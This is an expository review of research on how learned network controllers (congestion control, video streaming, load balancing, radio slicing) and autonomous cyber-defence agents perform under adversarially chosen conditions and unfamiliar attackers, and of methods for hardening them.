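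The learned controllers again lost the least, 7 and 12 points, while the others lost 17 to 30. LP, which is designed for background transfers that give way to other traffic, lost the full 30. When bandwidth repeatedly rose and fell, a queue built up over several cycles until LP treated the delay as a sign of congestion and cut its window. The window then grew too slowly to use the next rise in bandwidth.

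Chen and colleagues found that learned controllers adjust less smoothly than hand-written ones, contrary to one explanation they had considered for the learned controllers' better performance. On the pattern designed against Canopy, the average change in Orca's and Canopy's windows was more than six times that of any hand-written controller. The researchers suggest that these large, well-timed changes let the learned controllers follow the bandwidth more closely, but they base this on a comparison of how Orca and Cubic behaved, not on a separate experiment.

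The ranking also depends on which patterns each controller was tested on. If each had been tested only on the pattern designed against it, Cubic would have lost 7.7 points and LP 10.2, close to Canopy's 7.0 and Orca's 10.1. Cubic lost another 11 points under conditions that its own adversary missed and that were found only because an adversary trained against Vegas happened to produce them. The adversaries for Orca and Canopy may have missed similar weaknesses.

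### When the route changes

Chen and colleagues fixed the link's delay at 10 ms and expected that varying it would matter less than varying bandwidth. Mazilu and colleagues had varied both and got very different results. In each of their 50 runs, a single sender used the link alone for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds, they picked a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new empty-path round-trip time between 20 and 200 ms.

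Cubic captured the most bandwidth, with a recent version of BBR close behind. Three learned controllers, Orca, Sage and Astraea, did much worse. Astraea captured less than half of the available bandwidth, and Sage had the lowest average. Orca's rate collapsed when the travel time on an uncongested path rose sharply, and it did not respond when more bandwidth became available.

Mazilu and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the rewards. The rewards for all three learned controllers rely on the minimum round-trip time or maximum bandwidth seen so far, which become out of date when the route changes. Training was also too narrow. It included some step changes in bandwidth but no changes in the empty-path round-trip time, so the policies were never trained on a longer delay that wasn't caused by a queue.

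In a second test, the researchers held the empty-path time at 100 ms and made the link lose up to 5% of packets at random. Cubic treated each loss as congestion and kept slowing down. BBR's rate collapsed too, because the losses exceeded the new version's built-in 2% limit. The three learned controllers withstood the losses and did slightly better than in the first test, but they used less bandwidth than Vivace, an older program that continually tries small changes in its rate and keeps those that help.

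### Measuring against the best alternative

A loss of utilisation doesn't show whether another controller would have done better, so it can be a misleading measure when searching for weaknesses. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvNet* that an adversary designed only to reduce performance could choose a link with no bandwidth or one that loses every packet. Every controller fails on such links, so the failure doesn't reveal a weakness specific to the one being tested.

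Hè and colleagues avoid this by searching for high regret, the gap between what a controller achieved and the best achievable under the same conditions:

R(e) = J(best; e) − J(controller; e)

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of network conditions over time, and J is a controller's expected total reward in that scenario. The following invented example uses average throughput as the reward.

| Scenario | Best alternative | Learned controller | Regret |
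|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly dead link | 0.1 Mbps | 0 Mbps | 0.1 Mbps |
| 100 Mbps link with occasional losses | 80 Mbps | 20 Mbps | 60 Mbps |

Searching for the highest regret selects the lossy link, where the controller fell three quarters short of what was achievable, whereas searching for the lowest throughput would select the nearly dead link, where the controller could have gained almost nothing.

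ReGuard searches on two levels. The outer level is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses the conditions step by step within limits the operator sets. The inner level runs the learned controller and several alternatives under those same conditions. The outer program's reward is the gap between the best alternative's result and the controller's, so it learns to create scenarios in which the controller does badly and an alternative does well.

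The alternatives to Sage are the hand-written controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each controller runs on its own copy of the emulated link, and all the copies change bandwidth at the same moment. If the controllers shared one link, their packets would delay one another and spoil the comparison.

### A lower bound on the worst case

Nobody can calculate the best possible controller for every scenario, so ReGuard measures regret against the best one it tried:

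M(e) = J(best tried; e) − J(controller; e)

The best controller tried cannot beat the best possible one, so M(e) is never larger than R(e). If the measured gap is 60, the worst-case regret is therefore at least 60, apart from measurement error.

The paper also proves how far the true worst case could lie above the result. Let ε be the amount by which the outer search falls short of the largest M, and let δ be the amount by which the best controller tried falls short of the best possible one in the true worst scenario. Then

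R(found) ≥ M(found) ≥ M(worst) − ε ≥ R(worst) − δ − ε

If the search finds a gap of 60, with ε at most 10 and δ at most 5, the worst possible regret is at most 75. But the theorem does not supply values for ε and δ. Hè and colleagues note that it assumes a nearly optimal outer search and does not prove that any particular program achieves one. CCLab's adversary for Cubic shows how much such a search can miss. The lower bound found by the search is therefore solid evidence of a weakness, but whether it is close to the worst case depends on ε and δ, which nobody has measured.

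### What ReGuard found

The table compares the average gap in ReGuard's scenarios with the gap on normal traffic and in the scenarios from the next-best search method.

| Controller | Normal traffic | Next-best search | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage (congestion control) | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park (load balancing) | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (video), logarithmic scale | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

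Hè and colleagues summarise these results as a loss of 43% to 64% of achievable performance for all three controllers. Each controller performed close to the best alternative on normal traffic, at least on the measures given as percentages, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the weakness. For Sage and Pensieve, the next-best method of exposing gaps in performance was to choose conditions at random, and even this exposed large ones.

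In one scenario, with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's. This is consistent with the smaller average gap of 63.8%, which is based on a score that also rewards short queues. Throughput contributes up to 0.60 to the score and low delay up to 0.25, while losses subtract up to 0.15. A perfect sender therefore scores 0.85. A sender with 6% of that throughput, an empty queue and no losses scores 0.036 + 0.25 = 0.286, which is 66% lower. Average gaps of about 64% therefore suggest that Sage sent very little in many scenarios.

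Sage's main fault was slow recovery. When the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to bring it back to half its former size. When the bandwidth returned to 150 Mbps after a longer period of low bandwidth, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within a second, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100. The small window kept the measured delivery rate low, which may have made the link appear slow and kept the window small for longer.

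Park's fault was easier to see. In ReGuard's scenarios, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, up from 6% on normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle when it made 98% of its decisions. The rule of choosing the server that would finish a job soonest sent 81% of jobs to the fast servers. Park's 43.5% must be extra time rather than lost performance, because the largest gap was 204% and a controller cannot lose more than 100% of the achievable performance.

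The result for Pensieve is harder to interpret. The paper reports it only on a logarithmic scale, where 4.84 represents a gap about seven times as large as 4.00, so the result does not support a figure between 43% and 64%. The alternative also had an unfair advantage, because it tried every sequence of bitrates over the next few chunks using the future bandwidth, which no real player could know.

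Some of Pensieve's scenarios also come close to the dead link that regret was meant to exclude. In one case, the bandwidth was 1 kilobit per second, and Pensieve chose a bitrate of 4,300 kilobits per second where the alternative chose 300. A four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes at the alternative's. No viewer would wait for either, but the reward subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, so the scenario produces enormous regret. The size of that regret therefore reveals little about what viewers would notice, although Pensieve did have a real fault, since it often chose bitrates that a slow connection could not support.

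### Why the two sets of results differ

CCLab found learned controllers more robust than hand-written ones, while ReGuard found conditions in which they fell far behind. The two results are compatible because CCLab compares a controller with its own normal performance, whereas ReGuard compares it with the best alternative in the same conditions. If a controller's utilisation falls from 60% to 58% on a link where another reaches 95%, it has lost 2 percentage points by CCLab's measure but has a regret of 37 points by ReGuard's.

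CCLab's data support a different conclusion when read in ReGuard's way. On the pattern designed against Orca, Orca used 85.5% of the bandwidth, while Cubic used 95.4% and Illinois 95.8%, both with shorter queues. Across all six patterns, average utilisation was 88.1% for Orca, 87.6% for Illinois and 85.7% for Canopy. Illinois's queues were shorter than Canopy's on every pattern, and shorter than or about equal to Orca's. Illinois appears fragile in CCLab's ranking mainly because it started from the highest utilisation, 98.7%. An operator facing these conditions would have little reason to prefer a learned controller.

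The studies also tested different controllers under different conditions. CCLab used Orca and Canopy and varied only bandwidth, whereas ReGuard's congestion tests used Sage and could also vary delay and loss. Mazilu and colleagues partially link the two because they tested both Orca and Sage. Sage's poor result in their tests agrees with ReGuard's, and Orca's result suggests that its strength in CCLab does not extend to changes in route. They also found that Sage withstands random loss better than Cubic, which seems to conflict with Sage's 94% shortfall on a lossy link. However, the two tests used different loss patterns and probably different versions of BBR, and a controller can withstand loss better than Cubic and still use the link poorly.

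Hand-written controllers also have serious weaknesses. Ahmed and colleagues searched for conditions that widened the gap between available bandwidth and actual throughput, and found gaps of 85% for Vegas, 79% for BBR, 46% for Cubic and 41% for Reno. Part of these gaps is unavoidable, because no controller can use all the bandwidth the moment it appears. But when the researchers compared 17 Linux controllers with one another, each fell well behind at least one other in some conditions.

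When a high delay suddenly dropped, later packets overtook earlier ones, and an error in how Linux handled this made BBR stop sending for a while. With throughput as the only goal, BBR did more than 80% worse than every controller it was compared with. A newer version of Linux no longer showed the fault, but the search still found conditions in which the latest BBR was much slower than Cubic.

ReGuard compares Sage with the best of three controllers in each scenario, which is a demanding standard. BBR or Cubic would probably also show large regret if it had to match the best of several others. Learned controllers do fail, sometimes badly, where simpler ones succeed, but simple controllers also fail in conditions that other simple ones handle. None of the searches shows how often the damaging conditions occur on real networks.

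### Attacks on radio slicing

A mobile base station also has to divide its limited radio capacity into resource blocks and share them among services with different needs, a practice called slicing. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, argue that reinforcement learning suits such decisions because their effects are delayed and nobody has a complete model of the network. They accept that hand-written rules still work well when conditions are well defined, and warn that a learned controller must work with delayed and aggregated measurements.

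Those measurements come from other equipment, where an attacker could falsify them. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) describes an earlier attack that altered the performance reports sent to a slicing controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Rogue Cell* (2025) considers a cell that itself sends false reports to a program that steers traffic between cells. Such a cell could obtain more than its fair share of resource blocks, so in a network run by several operators, the attacker might be a legitimate participant with a commercial motive.

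Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, studied an attacker outside the network who can only jam some of the radio transmissions and cannot read or change the controller's inputs. They call the jamming reward manipulation because failed transmissions lower the reward from which the controller keeps learning. The transmissions really do fail, though, so the attack creates hostile conditions rather than false measurements.

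The simulated base station has 11 resource blocks to share among three services. Broadband needs 5 blocks, a low-latency service needs 3, and small connected devices need 1. In each time slot, the controller observes the free blocks, the waiting requests and their priorities, then chooses which services to supply. It earns reward for each successful transmission and loses 2 points for each service below its guaranteed level.

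The attacker can jam 5 blocks at a time and trains its own agent to cause as many failures as possible, using the rejection signals that phones send after a failed transmission. That is enough to jam either broadband alone or both of the other services. Broadband has a request in 60% of slots, the low-latency service in 40% and the devices in 30%. Jamming the two smaller services therefore causes an average of 0.7 failures per slot, against 0.6 for broadband.

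The trained attacker targeted the two smaller services. Without an attack, all three services almost always met their guarantees. Under attack, the low-latency and device services often missed their guarantees, at nearly the same rate, while broadband was hardly affected. In a separate recovery test, the performance of all three services fell during the attack. Once the jamming stopped, broadband recovered fastest, and the controller's reward gradually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked.

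Part of the slower recovery comes from how the study measures service. It judges each guarantee over the last 20 slots, in which the low-latency service makes about 8 requests. One failure leaves 7 of 8 successful, or 87.5%, below the guaranteed 95%. The service then stays in violation until the failure drops out of the 20-slot record, even if the controller makes no further mistakes.

The study did not include a hand-written rule, though its settings suggest that one would have done well. The three services together need 9 of the 11 blocks, so a rule could have the base station always supply everyone, losing only the transmissions the attacker jammed. Without that comparison, the results do not show how much of the damage came directly from jamming and how much, if any, came from the controller learning the wrong policy. If training had ended before deployment, jamming would still have blocked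 transmissions but could not have changed the policy.

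## Can a learned network controller be protected without making it worse?

An engineer who finds a condition that a learned controller handles badly can train it further on that condition. However, the controller is a single neural network that uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in all conditions. A change that makes Sage send faster after random losses may therefore also make it send faster when a full link causes the losses.

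Hè and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repair Sage with two kinds of further training. An earlier version of their paper identifies these as fine-tuning on recordings of Sage's own runs and training on a curriculum of increasingly difficult conditions. In the lossy scenario where Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's, both methods restored only part of the lost throughput. Both also lowered throughput on an ordinary benchmark where the original Sage had done well.

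On normal traffic, retraining widened the gap to the best alternative by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage. Park's gap was only 0.29% before retraining, so it would grow to only about 0.5%. Sage's would grow from 1.7% to about 25%, which would leave no reason to use it.

Training from scratch on a wide range of conditions has a similar drawback. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing on progressively wider ranges, and the controllers' advantage over hand-written rules shrank as the range widened. Each training update typically uses only 20 to 50 sampled environments. When the range is wide, the environments sampled for one update may differ greatly from those sampled for the next, so successive updates can push the weights in different directions.

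### Mixing hostile conditions into training

Chen and colleagues had more success with Orca. They continued training the controller on a pool of ordinary bandwidth patterns and patterns produced by their adversary. Each new pattern had a 20% chance of being one of the adversary's. They did not change the reward or the network's design.

| Test conditions | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Queuing delay before | Queuing delay after |
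|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern designed against Orca | 85.49% | 91.66% | 61.5 ms | 57.8 ms |
| Random patterns | 95.58% | 94.65% | 12.7 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Simulated patterns | 94.11% | 95.12% | 14.2 ms | 21.0 ms |
| Recorded mobile connections | 83.21% | 83.89% | 29.4 ms | 30.1 ms |

Utilisation rose by about 6 points on the hostile pattern and changed by about 1 point or less elsewhere. But queuing delay on the simulated patterns rose by 48%, a real drawback for video calls and games.

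The result also depended heavily on the share of hostile patterns:

| Hostile share of training | Utilisation, random patterns | Utilisation, hostile pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

Of the five shares tried, only 20% improved the hostile result without a large loss on random patterns. That loss is uncertain, because the paper gives utilisation on random patterns as 94.65% in its main results and 90.82% in this comparison. A share of 10% made both results worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that Orca became more cautious, since it is also rewarded for keeping queues short. Chance variation between training runs could also explain it.

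The researchers chose the 20% share using the same hostile pattern on which they report the improvement, and they did not train a new adversary against the retrained Orca. Hardened malware detectors lost most of their protection when attackers could use new techniques, and the retrained Orca might too. Even after retraining, Orca used less of the bandwidth on the hostile pattern than Cubic, which used 95.4%.

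### Choosing the conditions to train on

Genet, the system that Xia and colleagues built, chooses training conditions by comparing the learned controller with a hand-written rule:

Gap(p) = R(rule; p) − R(learned controller; p)

Here p is a setting such as "bandwidth of 2 to 3 Mbps, changing every few seconds", and R is the average reward over ten environments generated from it. Genet tries 15 settings, using earlier results to decide which to try next, and picks the one with the largest gap. Training then draws 30% of its environments from that setting and 70% from the previous mixture. After ten more training updates, Genet searches again, because the controller's weaknesses may have changed.

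When a known strategy does much better than the controller, the controller has something to learn. The gap between the controller and the best possible result is a less reliable guide, because it can also be large when conditions are hard. In one example, a video controller was further from the best possible result on one set of bandwidth recordings than on another. Training on the first set barely improved its results there and worsened them on the second, while training on the second set improved its results on both.

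Genet performed 8–25% better than ordinary reinforcement learning on video, 14–24% better on congestion control and 15% better on load balancing. The test environments were new but came from the same ranges as the training environments. These gains show that a well-chosen curriculum can produce a better controller overall, but not that it can remove a particular weakness from a controller that has already been trained.

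Genet does not prepare a controller for conditions outside its training ranges. A controller trained on links of up to 100 Mbps may do badly at 1 Gbps. Xia and colleagues also give no guarantee against an adversary. The choice of rule can hide weaknesses. When the rule was Cubic, Genet rarely selected links with random losses for training, because Cubic itself does badly on them.

### Why retraining helped Orca but not Sage

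The amount of ordinary traffic in the training data probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues used ordinary traffic for 80% of the training. Hè and colleagues describe fine-tuning only on difficult scenarios, either of one type or all types together. Such training would be expected to damage normal performance, because when Chen and colleagues trained Orca only on hostile patterns, its utilisation on random patterns fell to 34%.

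The curriculum may have had the same fault. Genet normally changes its training mixture nine times. By default, each change keeps 70% of the previous mixture, so the original conditions would make up 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the final one. Xia and colleagues put this share at about 10%. Hè and colleagues ran Genet for 20 rounds, twice as many as in the original study. If they kept the default, the original conditions would have made up about 0.1% of the final mixture.

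However, more ordinary traffic may not be enough. Xia and colleagues found that Genet showed little forgetting over its usual number of rounds, and that reserving a minimum share for the original conditions worsened its results.

The two controllers also learned from different data. Orca was trained on an emulated link, so it could try a larger window and observe the result. Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult scenarios. If Sage never sent fast enough in those recordings, they contained no example of the behaviour it needed to learn.

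Orca's design may also have helped. It multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, where a is the neural network's output and lies between −1 and 1, so the result is always between a quarter of Cubic's window and four times its size. Sage has no underlying hand-written controller. Orca's limit can't prevent serious damage, as the 34% result shows. Nobody has retrained both controllers in the same way, so the importance of each difference is unknown.

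### Mathematical checks during training

Canopy adds a mathematical check to Orca's training. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, described the method and tested an early version, and *Canopy* presents it under its current name. The early version came as two separately trained controllers, each with its own requirement:

- **Performance:** if all recent queuing delays are in the top quarter of the scale, the window must not grow. If all are in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
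- **Robustness:** an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The check passes a whole range of delays through the neural network and calculates lower and upper bounds on each layer's output. These bounds can be too wide. Suppose u and v both equal the same delay, which is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer computes 3u − 2v. The true result is also between 0.4 and 0.6, but a check that treats u and v as independent gives a range from 0 to 1. The controller certainly meets the requirement if the final range does, but it may still be safe if the range doesn't.

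During training, the controller earns a score equal to the fraction of its output range that meets the requirement. For example, if the window must not grow but could change by anything from −8 to +2 packets, the score is 0.8. This score makes up a quarter of the total reward, and Orca's usual reward makes up the rest.

The resulting guarantee, called a certificate, covers one decision at a time. It proves that the requirement holds for every delay in the chosen range, as long as throughput, loss and the other measurements stay at the values observed at that moment. Covering a sequence of decisions would require a model of how the network responds.

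In tests, Yang and colleagues could certify 50–66% of steps for the high-delay requirement, 62–71% for the low-delay one and 44–70% for robustness. Orca met the robustness requirement in fewer than 5% of steps. They used the certificates only to measure the controllers, and uncertified decisions still took effect.

A fully certified controller could also perform badly. One that never changed its window would satisfy both parts of the performance requirement, so the certificate does not rule out Sage's slow recovery. The requirement could even be harmful after a route change. If a controller mistook the longer delay for a queue, the requirement would stop it from enlarging its window.

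The measured benefits were clearer. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca's utilisation fell by up to 18%, while the controller trained for robustness lost at most 2%. The controller trained for performance reduced the longest delays (the 95th percentile) by 7–38% on links with small buffers and 29–78% on links with large ones. It used up to 5% more bandwidth than Orca on links with small buffers but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers, so protection did reduce performance in some conditions. The checks also slowed training to about a fifth of its normal speed.

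### Correcting individual decisions

ReGuard leaves the neural network unchanged and corrects some of its decisions as it runs. Hè and colleagues derived the corrections from scenarios where a simpler controller had done much better.

When the best alternative had beaten Sage by more than a set margin, a program compared the two controllers' actions step by step. It labelled a step "push harder" if Sage had been too cautious, "back off" if Sage had been too aggressive, and "abstain" if the gap was small, the alternative was not reliably better or the right direction was unclear.

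A second program then searched for combinations of measurements that predicted each label. It described them relative to normal traffic, which keeps the rules readable. One rule tells Sage to push harder when all of these hold:

- Two measures of packet loss are in their highest 5%.
- Round-trip time is in its lowest quarter.
- The recent delivery rate is in its lowest 10%.

The rule applies when a sender has slowed down after losses despite little sign of a queue. ReGuard then raises Sage's output by a small fixed step. When no rule applies, Sage's decision stands. For Pensieve and Park, the rules instead exclude some bitrates or servers, and ReGuard uses the neural network's highest-ranked option among those that remain.

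The table shows how much of the gap to the best alternative the first set of rules closed. None of the test scenarios were used to derive the rules, and those in the third column came from search methods that were not used either. Indago is a program that learns to predict failures, and the "low-performance search" looks for conditions that reduce a controller's performance.

| Controller | ReGuard's scenarios | Scenarios from other methods | Normal traffic |
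|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 85.0% | Random: 75.2%; Indago: 22.1% | 18.7% |
| Sage | 80.0% | Genet: 98.5%; low-performance search: 90.1% | 33.4% |
| Park | 79.1% | Low-performance search: 68.2%; Indago: 36.0% | 36.1% |

The rules improved performance on normal traffic as well, so in these tests they protected the controllers without making them worse. They also helped in unfamiliar scenarios, though much less in some than in others. The rules added little computation. Sage's decisions took up to 50% of the available 10 ms, compared with 41% without the rules.

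Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures in the protected controllers, added them to the data and derived the rules again. Sage's average gap fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and 3.8% after two, and was unchanged after the third. Park's fell from 33.5% to 2.4% over three rounds. This is a harder test than the one for Orca, because each search targeted the controller with its latest protection.

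The controllers may still be unsafe despite the small remaining gaps, because the search may have missed something worse. The search also covers only the conditions the operator allows. If the operator caps packet loss at 0.01%, for example, the result gives no assurance about a link that loses 1%. The usual setting for Sage varied only bandwidth, but other settings also varied delay and loss.

The study also left fairness between senders for later work. A rule that makes Sage send faster may be right when Sage has a link to itself but take bandwidth from others on a shared one. The example rule could also be wrong on a link with a very small buffer, which overflows before delay has risen much. Losses there would be a sign of real congestion, and sending faster would cause more of them.

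### Handing control to a simple rule

Another possible protection is to switch to a hand-written controller, such as Cubic, whenever the measurements look unfamiliar. An anomaly detector could trigger the switch when its score passed a threshold. This would not require a list of known failures, so it could respond to conditions that nobody had searched. None of the studies above tested this approach, but their results suggest some difficulties.

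Switching to Cubic would be easy in Orca, which keeps Cubic running. Setting the neural network's output to 0 multiplies Cubic's window by 1, which returns control to Cubic at once. Deciding when to switch is harder. If Canopy switched whenever it could not certify the high-delay requirement, Cubic would be in control for 34–50% of steps, and the system would lose much of the benefit of learning.

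A controller can also fail on inputs that look normal. One of ReGuard's rules for Park flags a small job arriving when a slow server is busy and a fast one is nearly idle. Each of the rule's four conditions holds for either a quarter or three quarters of normal traffic. If they were independent, all four would hold at once about 3.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75). An anomaly detector would be unlikely to raise an alarm, even though Park performs badly in this situation. Pensieve's failures would be easier to detect because they involve very low download speeds and extreme delays.

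An opponent could also trigger the switch on purpose. Suppose a learned controller sends at 90 Mbps on a link where Cubic reaches 60. An opponent who can create unusual bursts of traffic could keep the sender on Cubic and reduce its rate by 30 Mbps, even if the learned controller would have handled the bursts well. Random packet losses could do more damage, because Mazilu and colleagues found that Cubic kept slowing down under losses that learned controllers withstood.

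ReGuard's rules carry a smaller version of this risk, since an opponent who can produce the right measurements can trigger a rule. For Sage, each correction is small, which limits its immediate effect, but repeated corrections could add up. Hè and colleagues searched for conditions in which the protected controller performed badly, but did not test it against an opponent trying to trigger the rules.

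A higher threshold would make a fallback harder to trigger, but would also leave the learned controller running during more real failures. Requiring a long period of normal measurements before switching back would prevent rapid alternation between controllers, but it would also let an opponent keep the sender on Cubic with only an occasional disturbance.

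## Do automated cyber-defence agents cope with attackers they were not trained on?

An autonomous cyber-defence agent chooses and carries out responses to an intrusion without a person approving each step. Researchers usually train it against one or two scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules, and then test it against the same ones. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 security studies and found that 36 did not fully allow for changing conditions, most often because the other participants in the simulation, such as the attacker, never changed their behaviour.

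### The CAGE task

Most of the evidence comes from the CAGE challenges, public competitions set by a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CAGE 2, the simulated network described earlier, has 13 hosts in three subnets (sections of a network with firewalls between them). The intruder starts on a user's machine and must pass through the enterprise subnet to reach a critical server in the operational subnet.

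At each step, the defender receives four bits of information about each host and picks one of 145 actions, such as restoring a particular machine or placing a decoy on it. Scores are penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

The competition supplied two scripted attackers. B-line is given the shortest route to the server and follows it. Meander tries to take over each subnet before moving to the next, so it is slower but reaches more machines.

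CAGE 4 is larger. Five defenders each guard part of the network, and the number of hosts changes from one episode (a single simulated attack) to the next. Simulated staff also use the network and sometimes set off false alerts. The team loses points when staff cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts one. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600 over an episode of 500 steps. Actions take time, as Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, set out:

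| Action | Effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Looks for malware on a host | 2 |
| Remove | Deletes malicious processes and files | 3 |
| Restore | Returns a host to a known good state and interrupts its services | 5 |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a false service that raises an alert when the attacker touches it | 2 |
| Block traffic | Cuts a zone off, including from staff who need it | 1 |

### Training on one attacker and meeting another

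McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, to train one defender against B-line, one against Meander and one against both. They then tested each defender on both attackers.

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

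The agent trained only on B-line had a penalty more than five times as large against Meander as against B-line. Training on both attackers reduced the penalty against Meander by about a quarter but doubled the penalty against B-line. The average barely changed, from −61.4 (95% confidence interval −70.5 to −52.3) to −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7), and the intervals overlap almost completely.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that varied training reduces the damage from an unfamiliar attacker. In their experiment, a defender trained on a mix of attackers avoided the worst result of one trained only on B-line. However, a defender trained only on Meander had nearly the same worst result as the one with mixed training (79.0 against 79.2), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer mixed training.

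A single policy can handle both attackers much better than the MiniCAGE defender did. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a defender in CAGE 2 for 100,000 episodes, choosing one of the two attackers at random for each episode. Over 100 steps, it scored −14.1 against B-line and −16.9 against Meander. The simulator versions and defender designs differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the MiniCAGE defender had not learned all it could from training on both attackers.

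### Who moves first

CAGE 2 is turn-based, so its programmers had to decide whether the attacker or the defender acts first in each step. Real attacks have no such fixed order. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of changing this order after training.

| Order in training | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
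| Defender moves first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Reversing the order of moves lowered the score of the defender trained to move first from −17.2 to −72.7, but lowered the score of the defender trained to move second by only about five points. A likely reason is that a defender used to moving first can rely on forestalling the attacker, for instance with decoys, and this fails once the attacker has already moved. A defender used to moving second has probably learned to repair damage, which helps in either order. When the order was random, the defender trained to move second even beat the one trained on random orders.

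The assumption about which side moves first is easy to overlook. McFadden and colleagues say the defender originally moved first, whereas Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, say the attacker moves first as standard in CAGE 2. All three also worked on the McFadden review.

### An attacker trained against each defender

B-line and Meander behave the same way whatever the defender does. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model as the attacker and trained it separately against each of four CAGE 4 defenders. The attacker learned from its simulated attacks, while the defenders stayed fixed. The table compares the results with those for the standard scripted attacker.

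| Defender | Standard attacker | Trained attacker | Increase in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (King and colleagues' design) | −202.3 | −2,083.7 | 930% |
| Hierarchical, first version | −132.6 | −849.9 | 541% |
| Hierarchical, second version | −940.9 | −2,241.7 | 138% |
| Five separately trained agents | −171.1 | −1,716.7 | 903% |

The average increase is 628%, which the researchers describe as a loss of performance. A loss above 100% is possible only because the scores are penalties. A defender that earns points has lost 100% when its total reaches zero, but a penalty can keep growing. For the graph-based defender, the calculation is

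(2,083.7 − 202.3) / 202.3 = 9.30, or 930%

In CyberWheel, another simulator, the defender earns points. The trained attacker cut the defender's score from 4,574.6 to 35.7, a loss of 99%. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a language model, pushed the score slightly below zero, a loss of 101%.

The percentage change in a penalty also depends heavily on the starting penalty. The second hierarchical defender lost an extra 1,301 points, compared with 717 for the first, but its percentage is much smaller because it was already doing badly. An undefended network loses about 6,600 points to the standard attacker. If it would lose at least as much to the trained attacker, the graph-based defender was still preventing about two thirds of the damage, despite its 930% loss.

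Being able to learn did not by itself make an attacker dangerous. In CAGE 4, the attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning raised penalties by only 36% on average, and the second hierarchical defender did much better against it (−314.5) than against the standard scripted attacker (−940.9). Training did matter for the language model, which raised penalties by 183% before it was trained.

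The experiment assumes that the attacker can practise many times against a defender that never changes. As with detectors, this is more plausible for an attacker who has a copy of a commercial product than for an outsider.

### A damaging attacker written by hand

An attacker may not need training to cause losses of this size. For *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote an attacker by hand, without a search or a language model. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but concentrates on disruption and keeps returning to machines it already controls. The graph-based defender's score fell from −187.3 to −1,115.7 and the first hierarchical defender's from −136.4 to −842.8, making both penalties about six times as large.

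The hierarchical defender scored −849.9 against the attacker that Masukawa and colleagues trained specifically to beat it, almost the same as against Rice and colleagues' attacker, which follows a few hand-chosen priorities. The trained attacker was therefore not measurably more damaging to that defender. The graph-based defender lost nearly twice as much to the trained attacker as to the hand-written one, although Masukawa and colleagues tested a retrained copy of the defender rather than the released version. The two attacks were not fully independent, because Rice and colleagues wrote theirs in the format that *Trident* uses for attack strategies.

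Most of the extra damage came from the attacker's choice of targets. When Rice and colleagues gave the attacker the new preference for disruptive actions but let it pick machines at random, the graph-based defender scored −316.6. The score worsened as the attacker returned more often to machines it already controlled, falling to −539.2 at a quarter of the full preference for those machines and −773.1 at half.

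The same defender coped well with most other unfamiliar attackers, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat it. Rice and colleagues tested it against eight more scripts from *Trident*, and it scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker, with penalties between 98.5 and 165.9. Its penalty against the eighth was 205.7.

### Policies that carry over to other networks

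Many defenders store the network as a fixed list of hosts. The first inputs always describe the first host, and each output is an action on a particular host, so adding a machine requires a new neural network and new training. King and colleagues instead represent the network as a graph of linked hosts. Each layer of the neural network updates the description of every host:

new description of host i = f(W × average description of host i and its neighbours + b)

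Here W and b are learned numbers that are the same for every host, and f is a simple fixed function. Two such layers give each host information about machines up to two links away. In the flexible versions of the design, another shared set of weights then scores the possible actions on each host. A new host adds actions to the list without any retraining.

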